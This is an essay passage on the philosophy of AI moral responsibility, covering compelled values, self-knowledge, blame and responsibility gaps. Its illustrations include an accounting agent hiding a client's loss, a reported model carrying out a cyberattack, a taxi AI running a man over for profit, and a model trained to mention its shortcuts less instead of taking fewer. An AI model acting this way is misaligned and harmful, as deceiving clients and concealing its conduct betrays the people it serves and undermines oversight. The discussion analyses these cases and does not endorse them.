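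Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name an ability that robots lack, and engineers answer that they will build it into the next generation. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with all such abilities, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on values, might not be responsible, because of how it came to have its values.

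They rely on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves her long hours, and when she reflects on her values she endorses them, as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann governs herself and Beth does not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant way.

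The trouble with Beth's new values, according to Mele, is that they are compelled. She cannot give them up, or do anything that would enable her to give them up, and she did not arrange this herself. Mele applies the same idea to an agent that a devil creates with such values already in place. For robots, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent is not responsible for actions that come from compelled values.
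2. A robot needs some goal before it can do or learn anything, so its designers must give it one.
3. The robot cannot give this goal up.
4. So the goal is compelled, and the robot is not responsible for actions that come from it.

People did not choose their genes or upbringing either, but Hakli and Mäkelä reply that only some kinds of influence undermine responsibility. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uneasy about the killing, goes through a crisis and ends up as a peace activist. Such a change is easy to believe of a man, but they doubt that a robot could make it.

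The mercenary's story shows that people can sometimes reject what their upbringing taught them. But people also have values they could not give up if they tried. Most parents could not stop caring whether their children live, and they never chose to care. Hakli and Mäkelä accept Mele's view that compulsion doesn't need an agent behind it, so they can't reply that nobody installed this value. By their standard, a mother who lies to the police to protect her son is not responsible for the lie.

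The third premise is also doubtful for an agent that can judge its reasons. If an argument can persuade the baker's agent that his distress is no reason for silence, the agent can give up at least that value. Hakli and Mäkelä have in mind a robot that always tries to maximise a reward. Developers may use rewards to train a language model, but the finished model need not receive any while it works, so the reward may be part of its history without being a current aim. Training could have left it with other aims that no argument would change, just as childhood may leave some people with such aims.

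In *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen agreed that designed systems generally cannot be responsible, with some possible exceptions, and suggested letting artificial agents evolve instead. This would not satisfy Hakli and Mäkelä if evolution can compel values too. Gudmunsen's *Designing responsible agents* (2025) is more permissive. It examines several replies to design cases, which are thought experiments about agents who seem not to be responsible because someone designed them. Gudmunsen argues that each reply allows a responsible agent to be designed, but that some constrain the designer much more than others.

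The constraints on a designer would vary with what responsibility requires. If it depends only on what an agent can do now, the designer only has to build the right abilities. If the agent's history matters too, the designer may also have to leave the agent free to reject the values it starts with, including the ones the designer cares about most. Few companies would want to sell an accounting agent that might come to reject honesty.

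Unlike parents, developers can retrain an agent that reaches a conclusion they dislike, or go back to an earlier version. But in Frankfurt's thought experiment, Black could have interfered with Jones's decision and never did, and Jones still seems responsible. Similarly, if the agent's own judgement led it to hide the loss, the developers' unused power to retrain it does not make that judgement any less its own. So training differs from upbringing mainly in how much control it gives other people, which seems a better reason to hold those people responsible than to excuse the agent.

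### Knowing that an action is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that some artificial systems are independent enough of their designers to be responsible, but they doubt whether a machine could know that it is the one acting. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that a man was not ringing a bell intentionally if he says "I didn't know I was ringing it." Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that a responsible agent must be able to think of what it does as its own action, and that knowing every other fact about the action is not enough.

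Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller imagine a substance that changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta believes that infected people should stay at home. She takes the substance, but bad light hides the change of colour, and she leaves for the cinema. A neighbour shouts, "Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19." If Marta does not realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is. They say she is not responsible unless she can think, "I am going to the cinema with COVID-19."

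More ordinary information would not necessarily help. Suppose two robots, R2D2 and C3PO, know every fact about the room they are in, including that R2D2 is beeping and C3PO is talking. C3PO still can't deduce from these facts that it is C3PO.

The baker's agent could easily be in Marta's position. Suppose an accounting firm runs fifty numbered copies of the same model, and each can read a shared log. Agent 14 reads in the log that Agent 14 left a double payment out of a summary. It correctly judges that Agent 14 should tell the client, but it does nothing because it doesn't know that it is Agent 14.

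The firm could add "You are Agent 14" to the copy's instructions. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that a name or label is enough, since Marta knows her own name. The label would at least have to affect what the copy does, so that reading about Agent 14's mistake led it to correct its own summary. Philosophers disagree about whether first-person thought involves anything more.

Some philosophers explain first-person thought by conscious experience. If they are right, we can't yet say whether a machine could be responsible, because nobody knows what a system needs to have experiences. Sebastián has instead proposed that the basic form of first-person thought comes from self-maintenance, the way living things keep up the conditions for their own survival. He and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not maintain itself too. Others deny that first-person thought is a special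 kind of thought. If they are right, this objection to responsible machines fails. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that whether a machine could be responsible depends on which theory is correct.

The Marta example gives good reason to think that an agent must know which actions are its own, but it doesn't show that anything as demanding as self-maintenance is necessary. Suppose two accounting agents both track what they have done and correct their own mistakes, but only one also looks after its own power supply. It is hard to see why only the agent that maintains its power supply would owe the baker an explanation.

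### The model, the copy or the character

When Nora hides the loss, it is clear who did it, but with a language model there are at least three candidates. The first is the model itself, the trained network, which may be running in thousands of copies at once. The second is the one running copy that read the baker's emails and wrote his summary. The third is the character that copy presents, perhaps a tactful bookkeeper, which the firm might replace with a blunter one by changing the instructions.

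The copy of a model that carries out an act is the best candidate for having done it. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed Mythos 5's cyberattack, one copy of the model might say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, while another, starting from the same summary, carried it out. It would be odd to say that the first copy had attacked anyone, since it only answered a question.

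But a copy may stop running as soon as its task is over. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller briefly discuss the same issue for people. They say that whether someone is still the same person matters for punishing them later, but that people can be blameworthy for what they did even if they ceased to exist straight afterwards. So a copy could be to blame for hiding the loss even if nothing remained that could apologise for it.

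The model does remain, and its developers can change it. If nearly every copy would have hidden the loss in the same situation, the silence is evidence about the model, much as an act of cruelty can reveal something about a person. But retraining the model would also change how it behaves with clients it has never misled. If each copy is a separate agent, retraining looks like punishing someone for what their twin did.

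The character matters if Watson is right that actions are attributable to agents because they express the agents' values. A character acts only through a copy of the model that presents it, but the values might seem to belong to the character, since the same model can write as an honest bookkeeper for one user and as a swindler in another user's novel. If changing one line of instructions removes the bookkeeper's tact, it is doubtful that anything valued tact in the first place. Tact that survives such changes is better evidence of what the model is like.

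The different kinds of responsibility may therefore apply to different things. The silence may be attributable to the model, while only the copy has the record needed to answer for it, and any sanction would have to apply to something that lasts. The responsible agent might also include people. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) considers whether humans and robots can form a collective agent responsible for its actions.

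### What blaming a machine could achieve

Even if the baker knew which of these things to blame, blaming it might be pointless. Robert Sparrow has argued that it makes little sense to hold robots responsible because they cannot suffer. He thinks we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least conceive of rewarding or punishing them, and that nothing could count as punishing a machine.

Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, replies that there are several ways of holding something responsible, and some of them can apply to machines. People fine companies, although a company can't feel remorse. A system that learns can also change in response to sanctions, whether or not it feels anything. Tigard admits that this falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another, and that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than humans.

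A sanction can also matter to an agent without making it suffer. Tesber, the self-driving taxi that ran a man over to save time, has profit as its main goal. If it really wants profit, taking away its fares frustrates that desire. But Tesber may treat the fares it loses for running people over as just another expense, like fuel. The loss would work as a punishment only if Tesber understood it as a response to having done wrong.

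Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* what blame does for people and whether blaming a machine could do the same.

| What blame can do | Could it do this when the target is a machine? |
|---|---|
| Make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve | Probably not, because blame would not hurt the machine. Altehenger and Menges doubt that this is valuable anyway |
| Change the target's behaviour | Yes, if the machine can recognise blame and learn from it |
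| Start a conversation about what was wrong | Yes, at least among people, who also discuss the wrongs of slaveholders long dead |
| Protest | Yes. Pedestrians can object to a car that puts speed before their safety |
| Show what the blamer stands for | Yes. A diner can object when a robot waiter serves white customers first |
| Adjust a relationship | Yes. A household can stop relying on an AI butler that neglects its main duty |

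They conclude that there is some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They also think it would not matter much if the systems did not deserve the blame. Blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because it hurts, and that objection would not apply to a machine if blame does not hurt it.

Altehenger and Menges are too optimistic about how well blame would change a machine's behaviour. They suggest that it might work better on machines than on people because a machine that has learned its lesson would not suffer from weakness of will. But in the small training run that Google described in its Gemini 4 Argon report, the model learned to mention its shortcuts less and did not learn to take fewer of them.

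The other benefits mostly come from what people say to one another, and they could say it without blaming the car. Pedestrians can complain to the manufacturer that their lives matter more than a quick journey, and the manufacturer can act on the complaint. Blame can also be mistaken even when it harms nobody. If resenting an agent involves thinking that it showed too little concern for others, resenting a car that is incapable of concern is an error, even if the resentment is useful.

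The ability to judge reasons would make a difference here. A colleague's challenge was enough to make Nora ring the baker, and nobody had to punish her. If the baker's complaint could move his agent in the same way, complaining would have a point whether or not the agent could suffer. The baker would be asking the agent to recognise that his money mattered, and the agent could do so.

### Acting wrongly without being responsible

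Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes being able to act wrongly from being responsible for it. Deontic moral agents, as she calls them, can do things that are morally right or wrong. They must have moral concepts and be able to act intentionally, which she thinks requires mental states such as beliefs and desires. A lion does nothing wrong when it kills a gazelle, because it has no concept of wrongness. Responsible moral agents can also be accountable for what they do. They must be able to respond to moral reasons and to understand why their actions are right or wrong.

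Children are one of Semler's examples of agents that are only deontic. If a girl punches a classmate, people say it was wrong, and they seem to mean it literally, even when she isn't there to learn from hearing it. Another example is Lennie, the man with an intellectual disability in *Of Mice and Men*, who kills animals without meaning to and knows, to some extent, that he has done something wrong.

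Semler also points out that ordinary adults can do wrong without being responsible for it, as when a man steals a colleague's dog because someone has threatened him. If this can be true of a single action, she argues, there could be agents who are never responsible for the wrong they do. This argument is less convincing than the examples of Lennie and the girl, because the man does have the capacities that responsibility requires, and perhaps his theft counts as wrong only because he has them. Semler replies that it would be strange if an agent needed the more sophisticated capacity in order to have the simpler one.

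On this account, an agent that could only label the baker's loss as a wrong might be a deontic moral agent, if it had mental states and grasped what "wrong" means. An agent that could also judge moral reasons, understand them and act on them would be responsible. Semler argued in January 2025 that existing AI systems had no mental states and so were neither deontic moral agents nor responsible. By her standard, Huckleberry Finn doesn't deserve praise for protecting Jim, because he doesn't understand why it is right. Anyone who agrees with Arpaly that Huck does deserve praise will think this standard is too high.

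The distinction helps explain what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where something wrong happens and nobody is responsible for it. If a bank puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe takes some money, the giraffe has done nothing wrong, though the manager who appointed it has. If a government lets a child distribute welfare benefits and the child does it unfairly, the child acts wrongly. Whoever appointed the child is responsible for that decision, but on Semler's view nobody is responsible for the unfair distribution itself. A machine with moral concepts but little moral understanding would create the same kind of gap.

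### The people behind the machine

A guilty designer would be no less guilty if the machine were responsible too, although one worry about calling machines responsible is that it would excuse their makers. As the philosopher Michael Zimmerman put it, responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Two people who each do enough to cause a death can both be fully responsible for it. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine could distract people from a guilty designer, and that this may sometimes be a good reason not to blame it.

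Suppose the firm that runs the baker's agent trained it on client ratings, knowing that clients give low ratings to whoever brings bad news. If the agent could judge its reasons and hid the loss anyway, it might be to blame for hiding it. The firm would still be to blame for rewarding silence in training, just as an employer who pays bonuses for happy clients shares the blame when an assistant covers up a mistake.

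The opposite worry is that if the machine is not responsible, nobody will be. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there will usually be too many responsible people. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

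Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable in this sense for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. This departs from the usual view, held by Shoemaker among others, that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement. On that view the driver isn't answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement.

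Kiener defends the idea with the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that when someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who can't take his children to the beach today still has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver took every precaution and still hit the child, and Kiener thinks the driver's next best option is to answer to the parents.

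He then imagines that Carol has written software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Either different software or different tyres would have prevented the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against accidents, so both must answer for it. So must any testers, regulators or others who contributed and had such a duty.

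This creates a practical problem, because nobody can question everyone involved, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, which would let others turn to that person without injustice.

One could object that owing the parents kindness and an explanation doesn't make the lorry driver morally responsible. Kiener's second reply doesn't depend on whether we call this moral responsibility. He argues that a responsibility gap is a problem only if people need a kind of responsibility that is missing. He doubts that anything would be missing if everyone who contributed to a harm had to account for their part in it and was blamed whenever this revealed a fault.

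He may be right about the crash. Nobody decided that the car should skid, so once Carol, Dan and the others have explained what they did, there is nothing more to justify. The baker's case is different if his agent can judge its reasons. The firm can explain why it trained the agent on ratings, and the testers why they never tried it on a double payment. But none of them decided to hide the loss from him, so only the agent could tell him why his feelings seemed to matter more than his £400.
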